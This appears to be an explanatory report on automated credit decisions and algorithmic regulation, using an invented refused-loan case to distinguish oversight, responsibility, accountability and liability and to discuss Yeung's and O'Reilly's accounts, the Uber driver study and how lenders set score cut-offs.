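# Algorithmic Regulation and the Loss of Human Oversight and Liability in Automated Decisions

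## What do automation, oversight, responsibility and liability mean?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide questions about individual people, such as whether a bank lends to them, a public office pays them a benefit, or a tax authority sends them a demand. Legal scholars call it algorithmic regulation when such systems manage risk or change behaviour by continually computing knowledge from collected data. Much of the argument about these systems depends on a few everyday words (automated, oversight, responsible, accountable, liable) that writers use in different ways. One small case is enough to show how their meanings differ.

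### A refused loan

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies on a lender's website for a loan of 5,000 euros. The lender's application system requests her credit score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments. The score ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying, and hers is 571. The lender approves applicants who score 580 or above, so the system marks her application "refuse". The next morning, a loan officer sees the mark and writes to tell her that the lender cannot offer her the loan.

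The bureau gathered the records and calculated the score with a statistical model from a vendor, whose engineers chose which records count and how heavily. The previous spring, a risk team at the lender had picked 580 as the cut-off between approval and refusal, after estimating how many borrowers on either side would default. A senior manager signed off the cut-off and the contract with the bureau. The loan officer passed on the result. The financial regulator did nothing in this case, but it supervises the lender and can demand explanations from it and fine it.

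Nobody on that list sat down with the woman's application and asked whether she would repay.

### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without anyone exercising real judgement on the case. Decision support is software that recommends a result, which a person may accept or reject. Neither requires artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explicitly covers systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. The refused loan involved both, since a statistical model produced the score of 571 and a one-line rule compared it with 580.

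Whether the refusal counts as automated depends on what the officer could have done about the mark on the screen. If the officer cannot approve anyone below 580, the decision is automated and the letter is clerical work. If the lender's rules permit an override (a human decision that departs from the system's result), the software on paper only supports the officer's decision.

Human oversight may exist only on paper, because an officer with the power to overrule an automated system may never use it. When an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regards the whole process as effectively automated. The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the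 final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

That example is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because an officer who agrees with a tool may have reached the same view independently, and a high rate of agreement is as consistent with good software as with deference. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know what the officer looked at and whether the officer would have caught a mistake. The EDPS avoids this difficulty by advising organisations whose operators rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the decision is automated and design their oversight accordingly. This is a precaution, and the EDPS does not present it as a reading of the law. The legal tests are separate, but the British one uses a similar idea. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the United Kingdom's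 data protection regulator, defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

### In the loop, and able to do something about it

Engineers and regulators often describe people's role in these systems in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must act on each case, or on each case the system refers to them, before the decision takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but decisions can take effect without their approval. When the human is out of the loop, no one is ready to intervene before the decision takes effect, although someone may review the case later if the applicant complains.

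Definitions of these terms vary. *Responsibility and AI* (Yeung, 2019), a study for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, takes its definitions from an EU expert group. The group considers a human to be in the loop when there is a *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle. A capability is weaker than a requirement, so an officer who could open every file but never does would meet this definition but not the stricter one above. The group also uses "human in command" for the power to oversee a system's activity as a whole and to decide when, or whether, to use it. In the loan case, the senior manager has that power.

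In finance, the phrase "human in the loop" has moved even further from its original meaning. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020) proposes putting "the human in the loop" by making senior managers personally responsible for their firms' AI. This would not require anyone to check individual cases.

The loan officer is in the loop by position, since the refusal does not reach the woman until the officer sends it. Human oversight, however, is a person's ability to understand, question, change or stop what a decision system does, and an officer without override powers has none of it. The officer cannot see the bureau's records and does not know why the score was 571 rather than 591. If the officer declined to send the letter, the lender still would not pay out the money. Other people at the lender oversee the system as a whole, but nobody oversees this case.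 The risk team can move the cut-off for everybody at once, probably at the next quarterly review, and the senior manager can stop buying the scores.

The EDPS requires more than ability. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. These are good aims, but using them as definitions has a drawback, because oversight then qualifies only if it succeeds. A reviewer who read every file carefully and found the software right each time would have improved nothing, and so would not have exercised meaningful oversight. If oversight is defined as an ability, researchers can test whether it does any good.

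### Responsibility

"Responsible" is the most ambiguous of these terms. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, about a sea captain who lost his ship. In the story, the captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and the story ends with the statement that he is morally responsible for many deaths. Hart distinguished four senses of the word: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct. The legal philosopher John Gardner complained that philosophers continued to use whichever sense their argument needed at the time.

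A storm can be responsible for something only in the sense of causing it. Yeung reports that, on the majority view, machines cannot bear moral responsibility because they lack intentions and awareness of what they are doing. On that view, a credit score can also be responsible only in the causal sense.

One rough way to find causal responsibility is to take a party out of the story and see what changes. Without the officer, the woman would still be refused, perhaps by automatic email. If the cut-off were 570 instead of 580, she would get her loan. By this test, the risk team, which chose the cut-off months before she applied, did far more to cause the refusal than the officer who signed the letter. The vendor's weights and the bureau's records also mattered, because a different weight or record could have raised her score enough to pass.

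Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. It concerns what the holder ought to do, whereas causal responsibility concerns what has already happened. The officer's role is to send correct letters promptly, and the officer did. Yeung draws on earlier writers on robotics to argue that role responsibility is never enough by itself, because harm can occur even when everyone fulfils the duties of their role, and the list of duties will not settle who should answer for it. A person can also have these duties without being close to the case. The legal scholar Peter Cane argues that role responsibility rests on authority and power, not on a person's physical and mental capacities. If he is right, the senior manager has role responsibility for the cut-off even though she never saw the application, and even if she cannot understand the statistics behind it.

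A person or body is morally responsible for an outcome if others can fairly ask them to answer for it, and can blame them if it was wrongful. This usually requires control and knowledge, meaning that the person could have acted otherwise and knew the relevant facts. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for an answer but no person meets these conditions. The officer meets neither condition. He may feel responsible because he signed the letter and heard the woman's disappointment on the telephone. That feeling is understandable, but it does not make him blameworthy.

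Ignorance is not always an excuse. Yeung cites the legal philosopher John Oberdiek for the principle that people owe one another reasonable care in finding things out. A fact can therefore count against someone who didn't know it but easily could have. An officer who had seen the same odd entry in a dozen files from the bureau and asked no questions would have a weaker excuse than the officer in the story.

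### Accountability

Accountability is narrower than responsibility because it needs at least two parties. In the standard definition, from public administration scholar Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), it is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. But consequences must be possible, Bovens argues, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

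The senior manager is accountable to the regulator in this full sense. The officer is accountable to a supervisor for the letter but to nobody for the score. The woman has more reason than anyone to ask questions, but she is a weak forum on her own. She can request reasons and the lender may send some, but if they are poor she can do little unless a court, an ombudsman or the regulator takes up her complaint. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, which gives forums information but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

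Under this definition, a regulator can still hold a lender accountable for using a model that nobody there can explain. The senior manager cannot explain the 571, but the regulator can ask her why the lender relies on such a model, and can penalise the lender if her answer is bad. Zetzsche and colleagues therefore seem to overstate a common claim when they say that the "black box" problem, in which nobody understands how some AI works or why it did what it did, makes accountability impossible. The managerial responsibility they recommend depends on the regulator being able to ask that question and impose that penalty. Opacity does prevent the lender from telling the applicant why it refused her. The lender can say that it chose its supplier carefully, which may satisfy a regulator but does not explain her refusal.

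### Liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or suffer a penalty for a harm or a breach. Liability and blame often fall on different parties. According to Yeung, this is because moral philosophers have mostly studied the conduct of the person who acted, while courts and legislators also give weight to the victim's interest in security and to how a society spreads its risks.

The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules by academic lawyers, give a convenient overview of the grounds for liability. The opening article, which Oertel (2024) quotes, attributes damage to a person on any of three grounds: their own fault, their abnormally dangerous activity, or the conduct of an auxiliary, meaning someone who acts on their behalf.

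- **Fault-based liability** requires conduct below the standard that the law sets, whether on purpose or through carelessness. In the English and American law of negligence, as Yeung explains, the victim need not prove what was in the other party's mind. The question is whether that party owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm.
- **Strict liability** requires no fault. Lending money is hardly an abnormally dangerous activity, but strict rules reach well beyond dangerous activities. European manufacturers answer for defective products on this basis, and a trespasser is liable for walking on someone's land even after an innocent mistake about the boundary.
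- **Liability for the acts of others**, or vicarious liability, makes an employer answer for an employee's unlawful conduct in the course of the job. The employer need not have done anything wrong, but the employee must have.

Suppose that, in the loan case, a clerk at the bureau merged the records of two women with the same name without comparing their dates of birth, so the applicant's file contains the other woman's unpaid telephone bill. Under these rules, the bureau may have to pay for the clerk's carelessness, but the loan officer who took the angry call owes nothing.

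Now suppose that every employee took proper care, and that the law entitles applicants to specific reasons for a refusal, with no exception for careful lenders. A software update that staff had carefully tested drops the reasons from the woman's letter. The lender is not vicariously liable, because no employee did wrong, but it is liable for its own breach. It may be liable even if the woman lost nothing, for example because another lender gave her the same loan on the same terms that afternoon. Yeung makes this distinction for human rights, where violations and tangible harm can each occur without the other.

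In the original version, with accurate records and a lawful cut-off, quite possibly nobody is liable and nobody did anything wrong, even though the woman still has no loan. Showing that she was wronged requires an argument about the records, the cut-off or the way the lender treated her, because a bad outcome alone does not establish a wrong.

### Two claims about automation

Critics of automated decisions make two claims, often together. One is that automation removes human judgement from the decision. The other is that it means people or firms no longer have to answer for the decision.

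The claim about human judgement and the claim about answering for decisions need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. A lender could let software settle every application and still explain itself to a regulator and pay for every error. Another lender could have experienced staff read every file in a country where no court or regulator would ask why they refused an applicant. Testing the claim about judgement requires finding out who can override the system's result, what they see when they look at a case, and how often they override it. The claim about answering for decisions depends on what courts, regulators and employers do afterwards, and to whom.

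The claim about judgement also needs careful wording, because somebody chose the figure of 580. That choice was a human judgement about how much risk the lender would accept from thousands of people the risk team would never meet, and it settled this woman's application months before she made it.

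## What is algorithmic regulation?

The lender in the loan case set a standard once, and software applied it to every applicant after that. In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments regulate in a similar way, but keep changing the standard as results came in. He called this algorithmic regulation. The legal scholar Karen Yeung later defined the term to cover businesses as well as governments, and a good deal of research builds on her definition.

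### O'Reilly's proposal

O'Reilly made his case in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, the last chapter of Code for America's *Beyond Transparency* (2013), a collection about open government data. He uses "regulation" roughly as an engineer would. A car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air, an autopilot keeps an aircraft on course, and a card company monitors charges to catch fraud. According to O'Reilly, a successful system of algorithmic regulation has four characteristics:

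- a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
- real-time measurement of progress towards that outcome;
- algorithms, by which he means sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive;
- periodic, deeper analysis of whether the algorithms themselves are correct and work as expected.

O'Reilly complains that governments usually concentrate on the rules and seldom check whether they achieve anything. A former chief information officer of Honolulu told him that colleagues had resisted changes as "against the law", but when the officer asked to see the law, it was a twenty-year-old policy. O'Reilly wants laws to state goals, rights, outcomes, authorities and limits, and to leave the detail to regulations that officials revise as often as programmers revise code. His best existing example is a central bank, which adjusts the money supply when public data show that the economy is off target.

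In O'Reilly's fuller version of algorithmic regulation, the speed limit itself changes with traffic and weather, because the aim is safe roads and slow cars are only a means to that. A simpler system, in which cameras ticket every driver who exceeds the posted limit, would only enforce an old rule more thoroughly, and O'Reilly concedes that most people would find it alarming.

O'Reilly also wanted consequences to follow quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had begun using models to flag hedge funds that performed much better than similar funds, but each flag led to a long investigation of one fund. When Google detects a new kind of spam, by contrast, it changes its ranking rules and affects all the spammers at once. O'Reilly preferred Google's method. He advised governments to act on their data by hand at first, and to automate the interventions once they knew that these worked.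 His proposal therefore deliberately takes people out of individual cases.

O'Reilly acknowledged that agencies may reuse data they collected for another purpose, and that a system that tracks drivers' speed also tracks where they go. He recommended strict limits on reuse and data that outsiders can audit. He was less careful about customer ratings. Taxi apps such as Uber ask passengers to rate their drivers and remove drivers who perform badly, and O'Reilly claimed that this protects customers better than any amount of government regulation. His evidence was passengers' experience, and he did not discuss how the system treats drivers.

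### Yeung's definition

Yeung's article appeared in *Regulation & Governance*, online in 2017 and in print in 2018. She took her idea of regulation from the legal scholar Julia Black. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, Black (2014) defines regulation as an organised effort to control risks or people's conduct in pursuit of a "publicly stated" objective. The regulator need not be a government. Black (2001) had already described in *Decentring Regulation* how large organisations, associations and professions regulate without any government involvement. On that view, a lender can regulate too.

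*Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) explains that regulation in this sense has three functions. The regulator sets a standard, gathers information about what is happening, and intervenes to bring behaviour into line with its purpose. Scholars call these functions cybernetic, after cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A thermostat performs all three when it is set to a temperature, measures the room, and switches the heating on or off. On a road, the speed limit is the standard, the camera gathers the information, and the fine is the intervention.

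Algorithmic regulation gives some or all of the work of regulating to software. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Yeung (2018) defines the term as decision-making systems that regulate a domain of activity to manage risk or alter behaviour. These systems work towards a goal that somebody specified in advance. They continually compute new knowledge from data they collect in real time from the many changing parts of whatever they regulate. They use this knowledge to identify whether their own operation needs changing, and then change it automatically or prompt someone else to do so.

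Yeung's definition resembles O'Reilly's list, but it sets out what counts as algorithmic regulation rather than what makes it succeed. Software that pursues a foolish goal and that nobody audits could meet her definition but would not meet his criteria. This suits her purpose, because she goes on to question whether such systems are legitimate.

Yeung's definition also differs from Black's in covering far more of what companies do. Black requires a *publicly stated* objective, whereas Yeung requires only a *pre-specified* goal. The risk team in the loan case had a default rate in mind when it chose 580 as the cut-off, but the lender never announced that rate to applicants. The cut-off can therefore be regulation under Yeung's definition, though it may not be under Black's. Yeung's definition also includes systems whose success outsiders cannot judge because they don't know the goal.

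### Eight forms

Yeung sorts these systems into eight forms, according to which of two options they use at each of the three stages. The standard is either fixed or adaptive. The information is either historic data about what people have done or a prediction that the system infers from data. At the last stage, the system either carries out the consequence automatically or recommends it to a person. She also divides the systems more broadly into reactive ones, which respond to events, and pre-emptive ones, which act on predictions.

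The table gives an example of each form. The moving speed limit and the hedge-fund flags come from O'Reilly's chapter, and Durham Constabulary used the police tool to sort suspects.

| Standard | Information | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Historic data | Automatic | A camera system reads the number plate of a speeding car and issues a fine |
| Fixed | Historic data | Recommended | A bank's software lists every account that is 60 days in arrears, and staff decide whom to call |
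| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | A lender's software refuses every applicant whose credit score is below 580 |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommended | A police tool rates a suspect's risk of reoffending, and an officer decides about custody |
| Adaptive | Historic data | Automatic | A speed limit moves with traffic and weather, and drivers who exceed it receive automatic tickets (O'Reilly's imagined system) |
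| Adaptive | Historic data | Recommended | A regulator's model flags hedge funds that do much better than similar funds, and investigators take over |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | A card company's software raises or cuts a customer's credit limit as its estimate of default changes |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommended | A model that keeps learning from new payments sends suspicious ones to a bank's fraud staff |

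Some of these classifications are less certain than they look in a table. The software applies a fixed cut-off of 580, but the risk team may change it every quarter, so over two years the lender as a whole adapts the standard. To classify a real system, one has to specify which people count as part of it and over what period.

The self-adjusting credit limit raises a different problem because it combines two stages that Yeung separates. If software cuts a customer's limit from 3,000 euros to 1,800, the new limit is a standard, because it governs how much the customer may spend, and the cut is also the intervention.

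Whether a system's decisions count as "automatic" or "recommended" depends on what people do in practice. If loan officers may override a refusal but never do, the decisions are "recommended" under the lender's written rules but "automatic" in practice, so a researcher who reads only the manual would misclassify the system.

### Does the refused loan fit?

The refused loan clearly meets the opening condition of Yeung's definition, which requires either risk management or an attempt to alter behaviour. The lender's software manages risk by rejecting applicants with a high estimated chance of default. It is probably not meant to alter the woman's behaviour. She may pay her telephone bill more promptly in the hope of a better score, but the lender did not refuse her for that purpose. Ulbricht and Yeung distinguish systems designed to regulate from social order that emerges without a plan, and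 her new habits would belong to the second kind.

The requirement of continuous, real-time data is harder to meet, because none of the data here is real time in the ordinary sense. The lender checked the woman's credit record once, on the day she applied. The bureau might update its records monthly, and the vendor might have built its model from loans made several years ago.

The feedback is weak as well. If too many approved borrowers default, the risk team will presumably raise the cut-off at its next review. Yeung allows for this kind of feedback, in which a system may prompt other people to refine it. But the lender learns only from the applicants it accepts, whereas a thermostat still measures the temperature after it has turned the heating off. Because the lender refused the woman, it will never find out whether she would have repaid.

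On a strict reading, a single loan refusal by an old-fashioned scorecard (a table that turns facts about an applicant into points) is at best a borderline case of algorithmic regulation. Ulbricht and Yeung later defined the concept more loosely, as sustained and intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. This definition does not mention real-time data, and the refused loan fits it easily. However, they were summarising the concept in an introduction, and may not have meant to change the definition.

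Consumer credit fits the definition better once a customer has an account. Each card purchase and repayment adds data, and software can recalculate the risk, change the credit limit and stop a suspicious payment within the same day. Consumer credit therefore includes both clear and doubtful cases, often at the same company. The objection to constant monitoring is much stronger for a cardholder than for someone who applied for one loan, but the objection to unexplained refusals fully applies to that applicant, whether or not her case meets the strict definition.

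### What counts as a decision, a goal or a sanction?

Yeung's definition is short and abstract, and other scholars soon tested it on particular systems. A special issue of *Regulation & Governance*, introduced by Ulbricht and Yeung in 2021 and printed in 2022, collected much of that work. Several of its articles question the definition's use of ordinary words.

"Recommendation" is one such word. Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede studied two security programmes, one that uses airline passengers' booking records and another that searches for terrorist finance in data from SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. As Ulbricht and Yeung report their argument, the software in such programmes flags people for officers to examine more closely. A flag carries no penalty in itself, and an officer still decides what to do, but a traveller whom officers take aside already suffers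 delay and anxiety. Bellanova and de Goede place flags somewhere between advice and automatic execution.

Fraud flags at a bank can work in the same way. Suppose software holds a card payment until a member of staff has reviewed it. In the table above, this is a recommendation, because a person decides whether the payment goes through. But no person decides to delay the payment, and the delay can leave a customer unable to pay at a hotel desk at eleven at night, even if the bank releases the money the next morning.

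Bellanova and de Goede also doubt that every such system has a goal fixed in advance. In security work, the aim is often vague and can change as the work proceeds. This is a problem for Yeung's definition, though less so in lending, where a company can compare its defaults with a target. It also limits O'Reilly's proposal, which depends on a clear outcome to measure, because an agency that cannot define "secure" cannot tell whether its software has achieved that goal.

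The term "decision" is also unclear. Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton examined Haze Gazer and CycloMon, two United Nations platforms that map haze pollution and cyclones. These platforms fall outside Yeung's concept because they neither decide nor recommend anything. Yet the people who build the maps choose which data to show and how, and their choices affect what officials notice. Ulbricht and Yeung accept the criticism and acknowledge that the original article did not explain what counts as a decision.

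The credit bureau in the loan case falls into this gap. It calculated the score of 571 but did not refuse the loan. If a score only describes an applicant, as a map describes a cyclone, the bureau supplies information to the lender's regulatory system, but if a score is a recommendation, the bureau is part of that system. The definition does not settle which is right, and the answer affects how many organisations a critic should examine.

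Ulbricht and Yeung add that the concept tends to lead people to take data for granted. They compare algorithmic regulation to a factory, with data as the raw material, and observe that the concept directs attention mostly to what happens inside. The clerk who merged two women's records made her mistake before the data reached the lender's software, so someone who studied only the software would find every calculation correct.

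### Uber's drivers

In *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation* (2022), Eyert, Irgmaier and the political scientist Lena Ulbricht aim to give the three functions more content, and they rename them. Information-gathering becomes representation, standard-setting becomes direction, and behaviour-modification becomes intervention.

The change from "information-gathering" to "representation" matters most, because "gathering" suggests that the facts only need to be collected. Eyert and his colleagues draw on research into how people turn the world into numbers, a process in which somebody must choose which features to record and how. The figure 571 is a representation in this sense. The bureau produced it from the records that the vendor's engineers had decided to count and left out everything else about the woman.

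The study applied the framework to the Uber app, which O'Reilly had praised for its ratings. Uber publicly emphasises that drivers are free to work as they choose. The study found that in practice drivers could hardly depart from the company's expectations, because the app closely measured their compliance and influenced what they did, and Uber could exclude them from the platform at any time. Drivers had little room for professional discretion or small acts of resistance.

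O'Reilly and the Uber study describe much the same mechanism. O'Reilly saw a rapid remedy for bad service to passengers, while the Uber study found tight control over drivers. Both accounts can be accurate, because measurement that responds quickly to passengers is bound to put pressure on drivers. An evaluation that counts only one group's experience will miss the burden on the other.

Uber also fits Yeung's definition much better than the refused loan does. The company collects data throughout a driver's shift and wants to influence how the driver behaves, whereas a loan applicant interacts with the lender's system for only a few seconds.

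### Mixed forms of control

Software seldom replaces older kinds of regulation completely. In *Algorithmic governance*, Gritsenko and Wood (2022) start from three types of governance that political scientists already recognised. In hierarchical governance, an authority makes and enforces rules. In self-governance, members of a group or industry manage their own affairs, and in co-governance, public bodies and other parties cooperate. Gritsenko and Wood add a fourth type, design-based governance, which shapes people's choices in advance. Their standard example is a speed bump, which leaves drivers free to go fast if they are willing to damage their cars.

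In practice, regulation mixes these types, and Gritsenko and Wood argue that algorithms shift the mix towards design. Their evidence on speeding comes largely from a 2008 study for the European Commission. Police in Poland and Greece, among other countries, then still registered speeding vehicles by hand, while the United Kingdom had the most systematic automated recognition of number plates. If traffic police caught a British driver, the case went through the courts, but if the automated system recorded the offence, the car's registered keeper received a fixed penalty notice by post and could contest it in court. In Cyprus, the authorities presented their evidence only if the driver contested the fine.

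Gritsenko and Wood compare the notice to an invoice. The law on speeding has not changed, but the driver now receives the penalty first and has to start any dispute afterwards. Similarly, the loan has already been refused when the letter reaches the woman, and she has to find the time and the grounds to challenge the decision.

They conclude more broadly that algorithms make governing more efficient and leave those who govern less discretion. They base this on three cases (speeding, online disinformation and the sharing economy), which they picked as typical illustrations. The cases show how such a shift can happen, but not how often. Varghese (2026), who studied AI traffic cameras in the Indian state of Kerala, also lists reduced room for negotiation among the main themes of research on algorithmic governance. However, Varghese argues that scholars should study such systems within their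 own social and political setting.

Ulbricht and Yeung find no clear line between algorithmic regulation and the related term "algorithmic governance". They kept "regulation" partly because these systems often impose rules on people who had no part in negotiating them.

### Is any of this new?

Regulators set standards, gathered information and changed behaviour long before they had computers. Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken, writing in a discussion paper by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), *Algorithmic Regulation*, ask whether algorithmic regulation is really distinct from those older systems. They consider five possible differences:

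- algorithms can "learn", and outsiders cannot easily see how they do so;
- computers process information on a vast scale;
- they store enough of it to allow new comparisons;
- people hand over data casually, by agreeing to complicated terms of service;
- the systems change behaviour through default settings and nudges, which steer people without ordering them to do anything.

In their view, the more fundamental change is that the algorithm does much of the updating itself, in ways an outside observer cannot follow, while greater storage and processing power only extend what older systems did. They also regard the reliance on observation and default settings as distinctive. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Control and coordination through algorithms*, which presents the Uber study, similarly describes algorithmic regulation as more dynamic than pre-digital control.

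Lodge and Mennicken qualify their point about learning by noting that an algorithm never really learns by itself, because people choose its initial settings and determine what information it receives. Even so, these people may be unable to explain what the system later does with those settings and that information.

Hardly any of the five differences applies to the refused loan. A clerk with a printed table of points could have worked out the score by hand and compared it with 580. Computers made the process faster and cheaper and let the lender treat thousands of applicants identically, but the form of control is old. The credit limit that adjusts itself is more plausibly new, because no person sets the figure for any customer or needs to know what it is today.

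If a complaint about the loan would apply equally to the clerk with the pencil, it is about fixed rules, and replacing the software with a person who must follow the same rules would not address it.

### Regulation by algorithms and regulation of algorithms

Yeung originally used "algorithmic regulation" mainly to mean regulation *by* algorithms, as when a lender's software applies a cut-off to applicants. The phrase can also mean the regulation *of* algorithms, as when a supervisor fines the lender for using that software unlawfully. Ulbricht and Yeung welcome the ambiguity because they want scholars to study both, but it can mislead readers, since a government that promises more algorithmic regulation might be promising to use more software or to restrict it.

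Lodge and Mennicken argue that regulating by algorithm creates a need to regulate the algorithms themselves. They say that no algorithm is neutral and that a biased one can increase the power some people already have over others. Contributors to the special issue discuss regulating algorithms through data protection law, stricter oversight for riskier systems, and private certification of machine-learning models. Kira Matus and Michael Veale, who wrote about certification, expected only limited help from it. They examined similar schemes for sustainable products and found that no single programme had dealt effectively with the full range of concerns.

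Both kinds of regulation can also occur in one system. Bellanova and de Goede found that the security programmes had built-in privacy safeguards and redress procedures, so the infrastructure that controlled travellers was also supposed to control the software. They argue that people had great difficulty contesting anything in practice, because the safeguards were mostly technical measures for keeping data secure.

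O'Reilly wanted to go further and have programs supervise other programs, because he thought nothing else could keep up with automated trading. A financial regulator could supervise the lender this way by running its own model on every refusal and flagging suspicious patterns for its inspectors. Like the loan officer, the inspectors would then see a flag on a screen and have to decide whether to investigate the reasons for it.

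## How does a credit decision come to be made without a person?

The officer who wrote to the woman about her 5,000 euros had no say in her refusal. Loan officers used to make such decisions, but lenders took that power away from them in stages.

### From the loan officer to the model

Before computers and standardised underwriting (the assessment of whether a loan is worth its risk), bankers often lent based on personal relationships. Brookings' *Credit denial in the age of AI* recounts that they sometimes discriminated against racial and ethnic minorities. A loan officer might have been swayed by knowing an applicant's employer or by disliking her accent, and nobody could easily have found out which.

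Scorecards replaced much of this with arithmetic. Statisticians compared thousands of past loans, worked out which facts about borrowers were associated with repayment, and gave each fact points. From the 1990s, American mortgage lenders also widely adopted automated underwriting systems, which check an application against the rules of a government-backed mortgage scheme and recommend whether to approve it.

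Machine learning brought two more changes. According to Aggarwal's *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and the Regulation of Consumer Credit Markets*, lenders began to use more kinds of data, such as rent payments, phone bills and social media activity, and to analyse them with software that finds patterns too irregular for a table of points. Some of the new data cost nothing to collect. Brookings describes a study by Manju Puri and colleagues in which five facts about online shoppers predicted repayment better than a traditional credit score: the make of computer, the type of device, the time of day, the email provider, and whether the shopper's name was part of the email address. Each of the five also correlates with a characteristic protected by American law, such as race or age, and an American bank probably could not use them lawfully.

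The newest tools, agents built on language models, can read an applicant's documents and carry out several tasks in a row with little supervision.

### One application, step by step

Suppose the lender in the loan case also sends borderline applications to a risk analyst. The table lists the choices that led to the woman's result.

| Step | What somebody had to choose | Who chose it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
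| Data | Which records to keep and which questions to ask | The bureau, and the staff who designed the lender's form | Years before |
| Score | Which past loans to learn from, what counts as a default, how heavily each fact counts | The vendor's engineers | Before the lender bought the score |
| Cut-off | How much risk is acceptable | The risk team, with the senior manager's signature | The previous spring |
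| Referral | Which applications an analyst sees | The risk team | The previous spring |
| Override | Whether to depart from the system's result | The analyst | After she applied, if her case was referred |
| Notice | The wording of the letter and the reasons it can give | The lender's compliance staff | When they wrote the template |

Five of the six choices were made before she applied. The sixth, the override, can help her only if the referral rule sends her file to the analyst.

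Landlords, insurers and employers also screen people by credit score, according to *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). A mistake in her data, such as another woman's unpaid telephone bill, could therefore keep her from getting a flat as well as a loan.

The score only ranks applicants. To turn 571 into a probability, the lender looks at how many earlier borrowers with about the same score defaulted. If 12% did, the lender estimates the woman's chance of default at 12%. That figure describes the group, and she may differ from the others in ways the score leaves out.

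### The cut-off

The risk team then has to decide whether 12% is too high. In the simplest version, a lender gains an amount *G* from a loan that the borrower repays and loses an amount *L* on a loan that defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit on a loan is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is above zero, and the lender approves, when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* at 200 euros and *L* at 1,800, the cut-off is 200 / 2,000, or 10%. If about 10% of borrowers who score 580 default, the lender's 580 is the same cut-off expressed as a score.

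The woman's estimated risk of default, 12%, is above the lender's cutoff. Out of 100 loans like hers, the lender expects 88 to be repaid, bringing in 17,600 euros, and 12 to default, costing 21,600. It would lose 4,000 euros, or 40 per loan, so it refuses all 100 applicants, including the 88 it expects would repay.

*L* is an estimate that depends on how much borrowers repay before they stop, how much a debt collector recovers and what the collector charges. If the risk team puts *L* at 1,300 instead, perhaps because a new collector has promised better recoveries, the cut-off rises to 200 / 1,500, or 13.3%. The same 100 loans now earn the lender 2,000 euros, and the woman gets her loan even though nothing about her has changed.

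The lender also has some control over *G*. If it charged enough interest to raise *G* to 250 euros, the cut-off would be about 12.2% and approving her would be just worthwhile, provided the higher payments did not cause more borrowers to default. A refusal at 12% therefore means that the risk is too high at the price someone chose.

When the risk team sets a cut-off this way, months before the woman applies, it considers only the lender's financial interests. The formula leaves out the harm a refusal does to someone who would have repaid, and the harm a default does to the borrower. Regulators can require lenders to consider such harms. In the United Kingdom, Aggarwal explains, a lender must assess whether the borrower can afford the loan as well as the risk to itself.

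### Referral, override and notice

Many lenders automate only the clear cases. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, draws on interviews with people involved in German lending and describes a traffic-light system. A credit bureau's score goes into the bank's own risk model. Green means immediate approval, and red means immediate rejection. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority in the clear cases.

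Putting the yellow band around the cut-off makes sense because a new fact is most likely to change the decision there. Suppose an analyst learns something that lowers an applicant's estimated risk by a quarter. The woman at 12% would drop to 9% and get the loan, but someone at 40% would drop to 30% and still be well over the cut-off. Each referral takes up an analyst's time, so the width of the band depends partly on the lender's budget. If the lender refers applicants between 8% and 14%, someone at 15% cannot explain their case to an analyst, however good their explanation is.

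Explanations can strongly affect a credit decision. A bank adviser told HIIG's researchers about parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. A caseworker can distinguish a few months of parental benefit from a lasting fall in pay, which a fixed income rule cannot easily do. But the manual processing depended on the adviser thinking to ask.

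Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, describe American loan officers who help applicants with the form and the documents but do not make the final credit decision. The application goes into an automated underwriting system, and the documents go to separate underwriters. Many lenders also apply stricter standards of their own, called overlays, and turn down people whom the system would have approved. Lenders usually set these standards in advance, so applying them adds no human judgement about the applicant.

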